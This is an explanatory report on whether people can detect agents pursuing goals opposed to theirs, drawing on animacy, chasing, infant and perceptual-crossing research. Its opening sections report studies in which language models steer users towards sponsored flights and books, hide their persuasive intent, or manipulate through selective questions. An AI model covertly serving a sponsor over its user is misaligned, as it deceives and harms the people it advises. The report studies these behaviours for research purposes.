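# Can people detect that an interacting system pursues goals opposed to theirs?

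## What does it mean to detect an agent with opposed goals?

Detecting an agent with opposed goals means noticing that its behaviour works towards an outcome that would set back one's own aims. An agent is anything, conscious or not, that directs its behaviour at a goal and adjusts that behaviour to circumstances. It may be a person, an animal, an organisation or a computer program. Psychologists have studied parts of this ability with animated shapes, with partners who interact only through touch, and with experts who have a reason to mislead. Now that large language models (LLMs, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) give advice to the public, researchers also test whether users notice when an artificial adviser serves somebody else's interest.

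For example, a traveller might ask a website's assistant to recommend a flight without knowing all the options. Two flights would suit her equally well, but one costs nearly twice as much and earns the assistant's owner a commission. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation with 23 language models. Their instructions encouraged each model to favour the sponsoring airlines but left it room to decline. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Claude 4.5 Opus did so in 28% of trials and Grok 4.1 Fast in 83%. No human travellers took part, so the study shows that models can give such advice, but not whether anyone would notice it.

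### Four achievements

The traveller could get four different things right. Agent recognition is judging that an agent is present, rather than an object or a recording. She can tell from the replies, which adjust to what she types. The humanness judgement is deciding whether the agent is a person or a machine. Goal attribution is working out what the agent is trying to achieve, including whether it helps or hinders her. Response capacity is being able to act suitably towards the agent, for instance by questioning the recommendation, checking the fare elsewhere, refusing or leaving.

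A person can succeed at one of these without succeeding at the others. If the website labels its assistant as an AI, agent recognition and the humanness judgement take the traveller no effort, but she still doesn't know who profits from the advice. She can also respond well without attributing any goal. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a short request for a neutral comparison table counters sponsored recommendations in twelve LLMs, so a traveller who makes that request out of habit protects herself without suspecting anyone. Conversely, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) point out in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* that learning of an AI's manipulation does not teach a user how to resist it.

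### Opposed goals, mistakes and persuasion

One party's goal is opposed to another's when achieving it makes the other party less likely to achieve theirs. Opposition therefore depends on the two parties and the particular encounter, so the same adviser can be opposed to one customer and not to the next. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a simulation of shopping assistants, includes cases in which the sponsored product is the best one for the buyer. In those cases, the commercial interest is still present but does not make the buyer worse off.

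Bad advice can come from simple error. An assistant that misreads a fare table may recommend the more expensive flight, but random misreadings would lead it to recommend the cheaper one about as often, and the errors would not follow the commission if it moved to another airline. Incompetence is harder to distinguish from an opposed goal because it can be systematic. If the assistant's data leave out a budget carrier, every customer who would have flown with that carrier overpays. To separate the two, one has to change the circumstances. If the cheapest airline starts paying the commission instead, a commission-seeking assistant will change its recommendations and an incompetent one will not. Wu and colleagues applied a limited version of this logic by drawing the sponsoring airlines at random for each trial, so that a model's bias towards particular brands would not be mistaken for favouring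 the sponsor. A traveller sees only one conversation and cannot make this comparison.

In open competition, such as a chess game or an auction, opponents have opposed goals and do not conceal them, so almost all the difficulty is in responding. A hidden objective, by contrast, is an aim that a system pursues without telling its user.

Honest persuasion doesn't require concealment either. The assistant could disclose its commission and argue for the more expensive ticket because it is refundable, which matters to someone whose plans may change. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, calls this rational persuasion. It relies on transparent goals, relevant facts and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the listener examines it.

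Manipulation is steering someone's beliefs or choices covertly or by exploiting weaknesses in their judgement, so it need not be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that people commonly count nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as manipulative, though all three are hard to miss. These are counterexamples to an influential account, also described there, that treats all manipulation as hidden influence. One possible repair is to require only that the manipulator's intent be hidden, since someone may notice the pressure and still not know what it is for.

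Manipulation does not require a false statement. *Selective Elicitation* describes a platform that chooses its questions to favour a product. A flight-booking assistant, for example, might ask a traveller about legroom, where the sponsored airline does well, and never ask how much the price matters. The traveller answers truthfully and the recommendation follows from her answers, so checking each statement for accuracy would not keep her from ending up with the worse flight.

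Manipulation and opposed goals can occur together, but either can occur without the other. A chess player may beat an opponent without manipulating them, and a health app might frighten a user into keeping up a treatment that the user wants to continue. Akbulut and colleagues would still consider the app's method harmful, because they distinguish process harm, which is damage to a person's capacity to reason, from outcome harm, which depends on whether the resulting belief or action works against that person's interests.

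### Goals without human intentions

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* how manipulative behaviour can arise without anyone planning it, although ordinary talk of goals and manipulation suggests a plan. A language model may imitate manipulative passages in the human writing it was trained on. Training that rewards clicks, approval or viewing time can also produce manipulative behaviour. For example, a video service might adjust its recommendations to maximise viewing time. If long series score well because viewers who have already watched for hours feel unable to stop, the system will recommend more of them, though no engineer asked it to exploit that weakness.

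Carroll and colleagues distinguish an incentive from an intent. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training, though it may not pursue that incentive if its data is limited or its training insufficient. A system has an intent, in their thin sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One possible test they mention is to alter the situation and see whether the system changes its behaviour in a way that preserves its influence over the person.

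Some philosophers also require intention. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* summarises Robert Noggle's theory, which holds that a manipulator intends the victim to make a mistake. The argument for requiring intention is that it separates purposeful influence from accident. Michael Klenk's indifference view uses function to make the same distinction. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that a website's design can serve a function even if no individual intended the result. The functional approach suits the question of detection better, since a user has to cope with what the system does whether or not it has anything like a human purpose.

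A goal is what behaviour is organised to bring about. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) also use "hidden intentions" functionally in *Unknown Unknowns*, without assuming that the models they study are conscious. The definition of an agent includes adjustment to circumstances because otherwise every regular side effect would count as a goal. Defining goals functionally does not excuse the people who build a system. Carroll and colleagues hold designers responsible for a system's safety even when its behaviour surprises them.

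### Dissociation and null results

A dissociation is evidence that one ability can succeed or change while another does not. If a course made people better at spotting commission-driven advice but left their purchases as poor as before, that would be a single dissociation between goal attribution and response capacity. However, the purchasing test might have been too hard or too coarse to register an improvement. If a second course taught only the habit of requesting a comparison table, and improved purchases without improving anyone's ability to spot the commission, the two results together would form a double dissociation. An insensitive test would not easily explain this pattern, because each test would have registered a change. The inference still requires that the first course had little or no real effect on purchases, and the second had little or no real effect on spotting the commission.

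A shopping experiment illustrates how much that condition matters. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot, and randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to promote those books, 61.2% of participants chose one. The researchers scored detection as the proportion of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, with zero for anyone who perceived no bias. The detection score was 17.9%, compared with 35.1% in another group that received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels. In that second group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, which was 5.7 points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

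The results do not support the conclusion that noticing promotion and resisting it are separate abilities. The 95% interval implied by the published standard errors runs from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1, before any correction for multiple comparisons. Salvi and colleagues had also planned their groups to detect effects of around 10 points, so they could easily have missed a smaller real effect.

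Even if noticing the promotion protected people completely, cutting their chance of picking a sponsored book from 61% to the 20% expected from random choice, the labels would have reduced sponsored choices by only about 7 points. The labels raised detection by about 17 points. If we treat that score as a share of people, 17 more participants in every 100 would have gained the protection, and 0.17 × 41 is about 7. The observed fall was 5.7 points, close to this figure, so its small size doesn't show that detection and resistance are unrelated.

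Similarly, a weak correlation between two measures can hide a strong correlation between the abilities they measure, because random error shrinks the observed correlation. The expected correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Reliability is the share of variation in the scores that is not noise. If a single survey question and a single purchase each have a reliability of 0.3, the expected correlation between them is only 0.3, even if the abilities they measure are perfectly correlated. The correlation also shrinks when nearly everyone fails, because the scores then hardly vary.

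Two measures can also move together without reflecting the same ability. In another group, Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to hide its persuasive intent, and detection fell to 9.5% and sponsored choices to 40.7%. The chatbot had toned down its sales talk, which probably made it both less noticeable and less effective.

### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Anyone who distrusts every adviser will catch every opposed one but also wrongly flag all the others. Measuring detection therefore requires both the hit rate, the share of opposed advisers that people flag, and the false alarm rate, the share of other advisers that they flag. The probability that a flagged adviser is opposed also depends on the base rate, the share of encounters in which the adviser is opposed.

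Take 1,000 advisers, of whom 50 are opposed. A user flags 80% of the opposed advisers and 10% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | 40 hits | 10 misses | 50 |
| Not opposed | 95 false alarms | 855 correctly passed | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged advisers, or about 30%, are opposed. The user is fairly skilled, but most of her accusations are wrong because the advisers who are not opposed outnumber the opposed ones 19 to 1. If 500 of the 1,000 were opposed, the same skill would yield 400 hits and 50 false alarms, and 89% of her flags would be correct. With the original 50, cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% would raise the share of correct flags to about 81%. Srivastav and colleagues found the same difficulty in automated detectors of hidden intentions, whose false alarms far outnumbered correct detections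 when such behaviour was rare.

No single base rate applies to all AI advice, because commercial arrangements differ between products. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), OpenAI tests advertisements below ChatGPT's responses for some users, Google places them in and around its AI Overviews, and Anthropic states that Claude will remain free of them. An advertisement below an answer does not prove that the answer itself serves the advertiser.

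Many experiments report how often people detect a system with opposed goals, but not how often they wrongly accuse an impartial one. Every group in the study by Salvi and colleagues encountered sponsored books that the system promoted in some way, so we don't know how often its participants would have accused an impartial assistant. In the two groups where the system merely placed sponsored books first, the published scores imply that roughly one participant in ten reported bias, and these participants identified the promoted books at close to chance level. This suggests that some people would accuse even an impartial assistant. The question itself may contribute, as Carroll and colleagues warn that asking people whether a system tried to change their behaviour can predispose them to say yes.

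### Measuring detection and measuring influence

Studies of detection compare what people believe about an agent's aim with its actual aim, while studies of influence measure how meeting the agent changes what people think or do. A common measure of influence is belief shift, the change in a person's rating of a statement from before to after a conversation.

Akbulut and colleagues measured influence in a study of 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants rated their views on public policy, investments or food supplements from 0 to 100, then either talked with a model that had a covert goal or read one-sided information cards. Afterwards they rated their views again and decided whether to take steps such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. None of these outcomes measures whether participants noticed the model's goal. Counting manipulative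 tactics does not measure influence. In the policy conversations, such tactics appeared in 30.3% of the model's responses when its instructions called for them and in 8.8% when they did not, but the two versions did not differ significantly in their effects on participants.

Whether an agent influences people does not show whether they detected its goals. People who hear good reasons ought to change their minds, and people who recognise that an adviser's goals oppose theirs may still decide that the advice is sound. A participant who passes over sponsored books may have recognised the sales pitch or may have wanted to read something else.

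## Which movements make people see an agent or a pursuer?

Psychologists have studied how people recognise agents from movement alone by showing them films and computer displays of plain shapes. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made the best-known film for *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). It lasts about two and a half minutes and shows a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moving in and around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. When they asked 34 students to write down what happened, only one described it almost entirely in geometric terms. The others wrote about living beings, mostly people, and often saw the large triangle as a bully.

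Such accounts show that viewers readily describe motion in terms of goals, but not that anyone mistook a triangle for a living thing. Heider and Simmel also animated their shapes to act out a plot, so we can't tell from the film which features of the motion produced the impression.

### Cues in the motion

A single shape moving on an empty screen can look alive. In *Perception of Animacy from the Motion of a Single Object* (2000), Patrice Tremoulet and Jacob Feldman showed viewers a small object that changed speed and direction partway along its path. Viewers rated it as more alive the more sharply it turned and the more it sped up. A rectangle that pointed along its path also looked more alive than one that did not.

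The usual explanation is that people see an agent when an object appears self-propelled. A billiard ball turns or speeds up only when something pushes it, so when a shape on a screen does either with nothing there to push it, viewers look for a cause inside the shape. This cue can mislead, since a balloon losing air also swerves and speeds up.

When there are two shapes, one can appear to react to the other at a distance. People tend to see a square as fleeing if it sets off before an approaching square touches it, but as knocked away if it moves only on impact. The difference is one of contingency, the dependence of one party's behaviour on what the other has just done. In *Temporal and Spatial Contingencies in the Perception of Social Events* (1976), John Bassili varied the timing and direction of two shapes' movements. Viewers saw an interaction when one shape changed direction soon after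 the other did. Whether one shape headed towards the other had more influence on the kind of interaction they saw. This suggests that timing matters more for agent recognition and direction more for goal attribution, though both findings rest on viewers' own descriptions.

Direction alone doesn't distinguish following from pursuing. Both involve heading for a target, but a follower keeps some distance while a pursuer tries to close the gap. Pursuit is evidence of a goal to reach the target, but a child running to catch up with a parent has that goal too. The goal is opposed to the target's only if the target would rather not be reached.

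### Finding a chase

Ratings and stories depend on how viewers choose to describe what they see. In *The Psychophysics of Chasing* (2009), Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl instead used tasks with right and wrong answers. In the detection task, participants watched moving discs and reported whether one disc, the "wolf", was chasing another, the "sheep". The remaining discs were distractors that looked like the wolf, so participants could detect a chase only from the wolf's movement in relation to the sheep.

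The researchers controlled how directly the wolf pursued the sheep by varying its "chasing subtlety", the largest angle by which its heading may depart from a straight line to the sheep. At 0° the wolf always heads straight for the sheep. At 30° it picks each new heading at random from within 30° of that line on either side. At 90° it may move sideways but never away from the sheep's current position, and at 180° its movement is unrelated to the sheep.

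A wolf can chase subtly and still approach the sheep efficiently. If all permitted headings are equally likely, the average fraction of its speed directed towards the sheep is sin(*s*)/*s*, where *s* is the chasing subtlety in radians.

| Chasing subtlety | Average share of speed towards the sheep |
|---|---|
| 0° | 100% |
| 30° | 95% |
| 60° | 83% |
| 90° | 64% |
| 120° | 41% |
| 180° | 0% |

Participants detected direct chases well, but their accuracy dropped steeply as the wolf's heading was allowed to stray further from its target. A wolf that can stray up to 60° to either side loses only about a sixth of its approach speed on average, yet its pursuit is far less obvious. People seem to rely on how direct the path is, so they can miss a steady approach by a less direct route. Gao, Newman and Scholl also found that the perception of chasing depends on directionality, meaning whether and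 how shapes with a recognisable front face each other.

People have to search for a chase, even an obvious one. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* found that each object added to a display lengthened the search for a chase twice as much as it lengthened the search for identically coloured objects. The study concludes that finding a chase requires an effortful search through subsets of the objects, and that chases do not "pop out". People are therefore unlikely to have a mechanism that detects any pursuer at a glance. Gao, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy*, model perception as a parallel search for goal-directed movement combined with a more selective process that infers intentions.

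The effect of subtlety may also depend on what else viewers can see. A dog on a leash lurches about as it chases a cat, but people can easily tell what it is after. Tang, Xu and colleagues use this example to argue that the limits experiments have found on seeing agency in erratic motion are special cases of a more general theory. If they are right, the level of subtlety at which people stop seeing a chase on a blank screen may not apply when they can see what is holding the pursuer back.

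### Escaping from a pursuer

In Gao, Newman and Scholl's other task, "Don't Get Caught!", participants steered the sheep and tried to avoid a wolf that looked just like the distractors around it. To escape on purpose, they had to work out which disc was chasing them.

A subtler wolf is harder to identify, which should hurt the player, but it is also worse at catching the player. Players escaped well from direct wolves, did worst at intermediate levels of subtlety, and improved again when the pursuit was so loose that the wolf was hardly a threat.

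As the wolf's pursuit goes from direct to moderately subtle, people get worse at both detecting it and escaping it. When the pursuit becomes subtler still, detection stays poor but escape improves, because the wolf is a weaker opponent. At 180° it wanders like any other disc, so a player who didn't know which disc was the wolf would survive about as well as one who did. The improvement is therefore not evidence that people can evade a pursuer they have failed to recognise.

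A better test would ask players after each trial which disc had been chasing them. If those who picked the wrong disc still survived longer than a sheep steered without regard to the wolf, they would have been evading the wolf without being able to identify it.

In later work, Gao and Scholl used escape as a measure of whether people perceive the chase, which assumes that the two are linked. Their *Chasing vs. Stalking* (2011) used the same kind of game but interrupted the wolf's pursuit. Players did fairly well when the wolf stood still or jiggled in place between bouts of chasing. They did much worse when it moved randomly for long stretches, but the same amount of random movement hurt their performance far less when it was split into short bursts. A pursuer can therefore go unnoticed by moving aimlessly for long enough at a time, even if it spends just as much of the game chasing.

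In both versions of the game, players knew that one of the discs was a wolf and that they were supposed to avoid it, so they only had to work out which disc it was. Outside the laboratory, someone who meets an unfamiliar agent also has to judge whether it is pursuing them at all. The escape results don't measure how well people make that judgement.

### Shapes that only point

In *The Wolfpack Effect* (2010), Gao, Gregory McCarthy and Scholl filled a display with darts that moved at random but always pointed at a moving disc. The darts appeared to be hunting the disc as a pack, even though they were not pursuing it and got no closer to it than chance would bring them.

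For comparison, the researchers used darts that stayed at right angles to the direction of the disc. These darts turned just as promptly when the disc moved, so the two displays differed only in where the darts pointed. The effect depended on the darts facing the disc, and turning when the disc moved was not enough to produce it.

When the darts pointed at the sheep, the false impression made participants worse at detecting a genuine chase in the same display. In another task, participants steered a disc around a screen divided into quadrants and tried not to touch any darts. The darts pointed at the disc in two quadrants and stayed at right angles to it in the other two. Participants spent less time in the quadrants where the darts pointed at the disc, although the darts there were no more dangerous.

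The effect persists when the darts are irrelevant to the task. In *The Automaticity of Perceiving Animacy*, Van Buren, Uddenberg and Scholl (2016) had people use a cursor to collect "food" dots that appeared one after another at random places. People collected food less well when the darts turned to face the cursor.

These experiments show that an impression of pursuit can change what people do when nothing is pursuing them. The darts gave participants a strong but mistaken impression of being hunted, so the experiments do not show that people can respond to a pursuer without noticing it. False alarms are also a disadvantage here, since anyone who avoids everything that faces them gives up a lot of harmless territory.

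### Do people see agents too readily?

One popular explanation for such mistakes is that missing a predator can be fatal, while mistaking wind in the grass for one wastes only a little energy. Stewart Guthrie used similar reasoning to explain religion in *Faces in the Clouds* (1993). Justin Barrett later proposed that humans have a "hyperactive agency detection device", a mental mechanism that makes them perceive agents on slight evidence and so encourages belief in gods and spirits.

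Suppose a person hears a rustle, and the probability that an agent caused it is *p*. If a false alarm does harm *F* and a miss does harm *M*, fleeing is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which means when *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, this threshold is 1%. A person who flees from rustles at that threshold will be wrong 99 times in 100 but will still be following the best policy.

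However, Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson object in *The Subtleties of Error Management* (2010) that this calculation is about what to do, not what to believe. A walker can correctly estimate the chance of a bear at 2% and still leave, so her caution needs no distorted perception. In this report's terms, the consequences of mistakes may shape response capacity while leaving agent recognition accurate, so frequent flight is poor evidence that people see agents everywhere.

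The chasing experiments don't fit a general bias very well either. If people took any hint of pursuit as real pursuit, they should rarely miss a subtle wolf, but they miss many. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that a disc on a screen doesn't threaten viewers, so they have no reason to lower their threshold for detecting agents. David Maij, Hein van Schie and Michiel van Elk tested a version of this reply in *The Boundary Conditions of the Hypersensitive Agency Detection Device* (2019). In several experiments, they tried to make participants feel threatened, then measured how readily the participants detected agents. They found little sign that threat increased false detections. Laboratory threats are mild, so real danger might still have an effect, but the experiments were a fairly direct test of the hypothesis's prediction that detection responds to danger.

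Expectation has a clearer effect. In *Agency Detection in Predictive Minds* (2019), Marc Andersen and colleagues sent participants into a virtual forest to look for beings. Those who had been led to expect an encounter made many more false detections than those who thought one was unlikely. Poor visibility also increased false detections, but by much less. Someone who believes agents are common should accept weaker evidence for each one, so the participants may have reasoned sensibly from a false expectation.

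*Chasing the supernatural* (Bai, Weisman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the perception of animacy from motion is related to spiritual experiences. The influence could run in either direction. Andersen and colleagues make this point about false detections in general: religious teaching may lead people to expect unseen agents, and this expectation may then produce the experience. Also, seeing a chase in moving shapes is not a false alarm if one shape really does follow the other.

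Overall, the evidence suggests that people rely on particular cues and expectations to detect agents, rather than seeing them everywhere. They can see pursuit where there is none because of the way shapes face, and can miss real pursuit when the pursuer takes an indirect path.

### Helpers and hinderers

People recognize that something has a goal before they judge whether it helps or hinders anyone, and infants are capable of at least a simple form of this recognition. In *Taking the Intentional Stance at 12 Months of Age* (1995), György Gergely and colleagues showed infants a small disc that jumped over a barrier to reach a larger one. They then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer when the small disc still jumped than when it took a new, straight path. Infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect, so the result suggests that they expected the disc to take an efficient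 route to its goal.

Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom made a much stronger claim about even younger infants in *Social Evaluation by Preverbal Infants* (2007). Infants watched a "climber" with eyes try and fail to get up a hill. In some events a helper pushed it up, and in others a hinderer pushed it down. When offered both characters afterward, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper. As *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* recounts, infants also chose the helper over a neutral character, and the neutral character over the hinderer. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom took this to mean that infants both like helpers and dislike hinderers.

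*Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* offers a simpler explanation. The climber bounced when it reached the top, so infants might have liked whichever character appeared with the bouncing. In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) responded by testing the bouncing against a social cue, whether the climber looked towards its goal. She concluded that the gaze drove the infants' preference, presumably because it showed what the climber was trying to do. On this account, infants can recognise a helper only if they can first tell what the other party wants.

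Other laboratories had trouble finding the preference at all. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) followed detailed advice from Hamlin but used animated videos and somewhat older infants. Sixteen of their 32 infants reached for the helper, the number expected by chance.

*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports a much larger study, in which 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants. The analysis included 567 of them, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and all the laboratories used a standard procedure. In the social condition, 49.34% of infants preferred the helper. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object up or down the hill, 55.85% preferred the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed from chance or from the other.

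The percentages match 149 of 302 infants in the social condition and 148 of 265 in the other. With 302 infants, the margin of error is just under six percentage points, so the study could have missed a slight preference, but not one close to the 26 out of 28 in the original experiment. The analysis left out almost half of the infants who took part, which is reason for some caution. Even so, this result should be given far more weight than the original one, and the hill experiment is no longer good evidence that infants this young prefer helpers.

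Infants might still prefer helpers when they are older or when the preference is measured differently. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that 11-month-olds looked more at helpers in a scenario with a ball, though the evidence was more mixed when characters behaved inconsistently. Looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach for one of two characters, and the ball scenario may produce a larger effect than the hill scenario. The study differed from the large replication in age, scenario and measure, so we can't tell which of these explains the different result.

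The failure to replicate doesn't show that infants cannot tell helping from hindering. An infant might understand that one character got in the climber's way and still have no preference about which to pick up. To choose between the characters based on how they acted, an infant must infer the climber's goal, evaluate the characters and act on that evaluation, and a null result could come from a failure at any of these steps. The hinderer also worked against the climber, not against the infants watching.

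## Can people interact with an agent without recognising it?

People taking part in an interaction, unlike people watching shapes on a screen, can act and see whether the other party responds. Even young babies seem sensitive to such responses. In experiments that Lynne Murray and Colwyn Trevarthen published in 1985, two-month-olds interacted with their mothers over a live video link. When the babies saw a recording of an earlier exchange instead, they became distressed and withdrew, even though their mothers' faces and voices were as expressive as before.

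The usual explanation is that the babies noticed the missing contingency. Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka (2007), in *Sensitivity to social contingency or stability of interaction?*, suggest that an exchange may break down when one party stops responding, even if the other has not recognised what is wrong, because it needs both parties' responses to keep going. To separate these explanations, researchers need an interaction simple enough to record in full.

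### Meeting on an invisible line

In *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment* (2009), Auvray, Lenay and Stewart reduced interaction to a single kind of touch. Two blindfolded people sat in separate rooms, each with one hand on a computer mouse and a finger of the other hand on a set of small pins. The mouse moved a cursor left and right along a 600-pixel line whose ends joined to form a loop. Whenever the cursor passed over something, the pins rose against the finger. Everything on the line was 4 pixels wide and produced the same touch.

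Each person could meet three things: the other person's cursor, a fixed object that only one of them could feel, and a lure that copied the movements of the other person's cursor from 50 pixels to one side. When the two cursors met, both people felt a touch. When someone crossed the lure, only that person felt a touch.

The moving object, or lure, copied the partner's movements in real time, so it moved exactly as a person does but could not respond to anyone. Participants knew that they might meet a fixed object, a moving object and another person, but not that the moving object copied their partner. Their task was to click the mouse whenever they judged that they had met the other person, so the experiment tested agent recognition.

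Ten pairs took part. *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (Lenay and Stewart, 2012) gives each object's share of all contacts and of all clicks.

| | Share of contacts | Share of clicks | Clicks relative to contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other person | 52% | 66% | 1.26 |
| Lure | 15% | 23% | 1.51 |
| Fixed object | 33% | 11% | 0.33 |

The last column is each object's share of clicks divided by its share of contacts, so it compares the objects but doesn't give the number of clicks per contact. For example, if participants had clicked 100 times in 1,000 contacts, they would have clicked in 66 of 520 contacts with the other person (13%), 23 of 150 with the lure (15%) and 11 of 330 with the fixed object (3%).

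Participants clicked on each other nearly three times as often as on the lure, but only because they touched each other about three and a half times as often. After a contact, they were about as likely to click on the lure as on the person. Of their clicks on moving things, 74% landed on the person. If they had been unable to tell the two apart, the figure would have been 78%, because 52 of every 67 contacts with moving things were with the person.

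Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014) recount in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans* that some critics concluded the clicks reveal very little, because clicking at regular or random times would have had much the same result. That is true of the choice between the person and the lure. However, random clicks would also have landed on the fixed object 33% of the time, and only 11% of participants' clicks did. Participants could evidently tell something that moved like a person from something that stayed put, but not whether it was responding to them.

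### Why two searchers stay together

The objects are so narrow that a moving cursor passes over them almost at once, so a participant has to turn back to feel a touch again. Deschamps, Lenay and colleagues (2017), in *L’engagement mutuel comme condition de succès d’un test de Turing non-verbal*, report that in the original experiment, the faster participants were moving before a touch, the more strongly they tended to accelerate in the opposite direction after it (a correlation of −0.72 between velocity and acceleration).

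Suppose Anna's cursor crosses Ben's. Both feel a touch and turn back, so they cross again, and this repeats. If Anna crosses Ben's lure, only she feels it. She turns back, but Ben keeps searching, and his lure moves away with him. Contact between the two people therefore tends to last longer than contact with a lure, even if neither person ever knows which they have touched. Lenay and Stewart call the repeated crossing an attractor, meaning a pattern that the pair tends to settle into and stay in. It has no fixed location, so the two can drift along the line together.

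Participants were most likely to click when they had felt many touches in the previous two seconds from something whose position they could not determine. This is a sensible rule because a person, unlike a lure, usually stays around. It fails when Ben is exploring an object 50 pixels away from Anna. As he sweeps back and forth over the object, his lure does the same over Anna, so she is likely to click on it.

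Di Paolo and colleagues tested the mechanism in a computer simulation. They put pairs of artificial agents, each controlled by a small neural network, on the same kind of line and improved them over many generations through a process modelled on natural selection. The agents that spent the most time close to their partner left the most offspring.

At first, the agents evolved to stop at whatever they touched. This works if one agent runs into another that is already waiting, but otherwise the two never meet. The agents did not search back and forth, as people do, until the researchers added a short delay between a contact and the agent's sensing of it. People may also sweep across an object partly because they react too late to stop on it. Di Paolo and colleagues predict that, if so, people with longer delays should make wider sweeps.

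The simulated agents quickly learned to avoid the lure but had more trouble with the fixed object, although the fixed object seems easier to rule out. This is partly because an agent doesn't have to recognise a lure that will soon leave anyway, whereas a partner can feel much like a fixed object when two agents sweep evenly across each other and keep meeting in about the same place. Di Paolo and colleagues suggest that people find fixed objects easier because they can relate each touch to the position of their own hand.

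The simulation shows that two agents can find each other and stay together without either judging what it has met. It can't show that people do it the same way, and the agents never had to report whether they had found a partner. Evidence of whether people recognise a partner has to come from their clicks and what they say.

### Conditions that improve recognition

All touches feel the same, so no one could identify the other person from a single touch. A series of touches contains more information, and people can use it when each object has its own sound. In a second experiment, Lenay and Stewart replaced the touches with a car horn, a lorry horn and a bicycle bell, one for each object. After two minutes of exploring, participants had to say which sound belonged to the person, which to the moving object and which to the fixed one. The 20 participants got all three right in 60 of 80 sessions,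 and in 17 of the last 20. Someone who had identified only the fixed object and guessed the other two would have got all three right half the time.

Froese and colleagues object that the sounds made this a different task. A participant could work out which moving sound was the partner by noticing which one came up more often, without recognising anything in the partner's responses. The objection seems right, and it also suggests how people who succeed jointly might each come to know which sound is their partner. Searching for each other brings partners into contact more often, and a distinctive sound lets each person notice this.

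Froese and colleagues removed the sounds and turned the original task into a team game. They told 17 pairs of players to help each other and gave each pair 15 one-minute trials. Each player could click only once per trial. The team gained a point if a click landed on the partner and lost one if it didn't. Players did not learn their scores during the game.

| | Contacts | Clicks | Clicks per 100 contacts |
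|---|---|---|---|
| Other person | 28,996 | 338 | 1.17 |
| Lure | 5,046 | 33 | 0.65 |
| Fixed object | 5,621 | 11 | 0.20 |

This time players were nearly twice as likely to click after touching their partner as after touching the lure. Had they been equally likely to click after touching either, they would have clicked about 316 times on partners and 55 times on lures, given how often they touched each. Frequent contact with their partners was still the main reason for their success, but they also showed some ability to tell the two apart.

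Froese and colleagues attribute the improvement to cooperation. Cooperating players can develop signals, such as taking turns to move and stay still, that a lure cannot return. Players took turns more in the ten seconds before the click in trials where both clicked correctly than in trials where only one did. But the game also penalised wrong clicks and allowed only one click per trial, which gave players a reason to wait for better evidence. A version with the same penalties but no instruction to cooperate would show how much of the improvement came from cooperation.

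Players also rated how clearly they had experienced their partner at the moment they clicked, from 1 (no experience) to 4 (a clear experience). When both players had clicked correctly, the average rating was 3.11. Players who clicked correctly when their partner did not averaged 2.75, no higher than the 2.89 average for players who clicked on the wrong thing.

In *The Feeling Is Mutual*, Froese, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues (2020) repeated the game with ten new pairs and found the same pattern. Players reported a clear experience after 44% of their correct clicks when the partner was also correct, 20% of their correct clicks when the partner was not, and 16% of their incorrect clicks. The paper notes that Hermans and colleagues found a similar result in adolescents with a shorter version of the game.

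In *A Sensorimotor Signature of the Transition to Conscious Social Perception*, Kojima, Froese and colleagues (2017) found that just before players became aware of each other, they received more passive touch, meaning that the partner was moving across them. After a clear experience, the roles tended to switch, and the player who had been touched began to explore the other. This fits the idea that people become aware of someone by noticing that person's attention to them. However, Kojima and colleagues re-analysed recordings from the 2014 game, so their findings don't independently confirm its results.

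### Does the person or the pair do the recognising?

Hanne De Jaegher, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Shaun Gallagher argue that social interaction can constitute social cognition, meaning that it can be part of the process of understanding another person as well as a cause of it or a source of information for it. John Michael and Søren Overgaard reply that the perceptual crossing experiment doesn't support this claim. In their view, the interaction brings people into contact, but a click still expresses an individual's own judgement. Lenay and Stewart answer that an individual ability to recognise the partner can't explain the pairs' success, because the individuals didn't have that ability.

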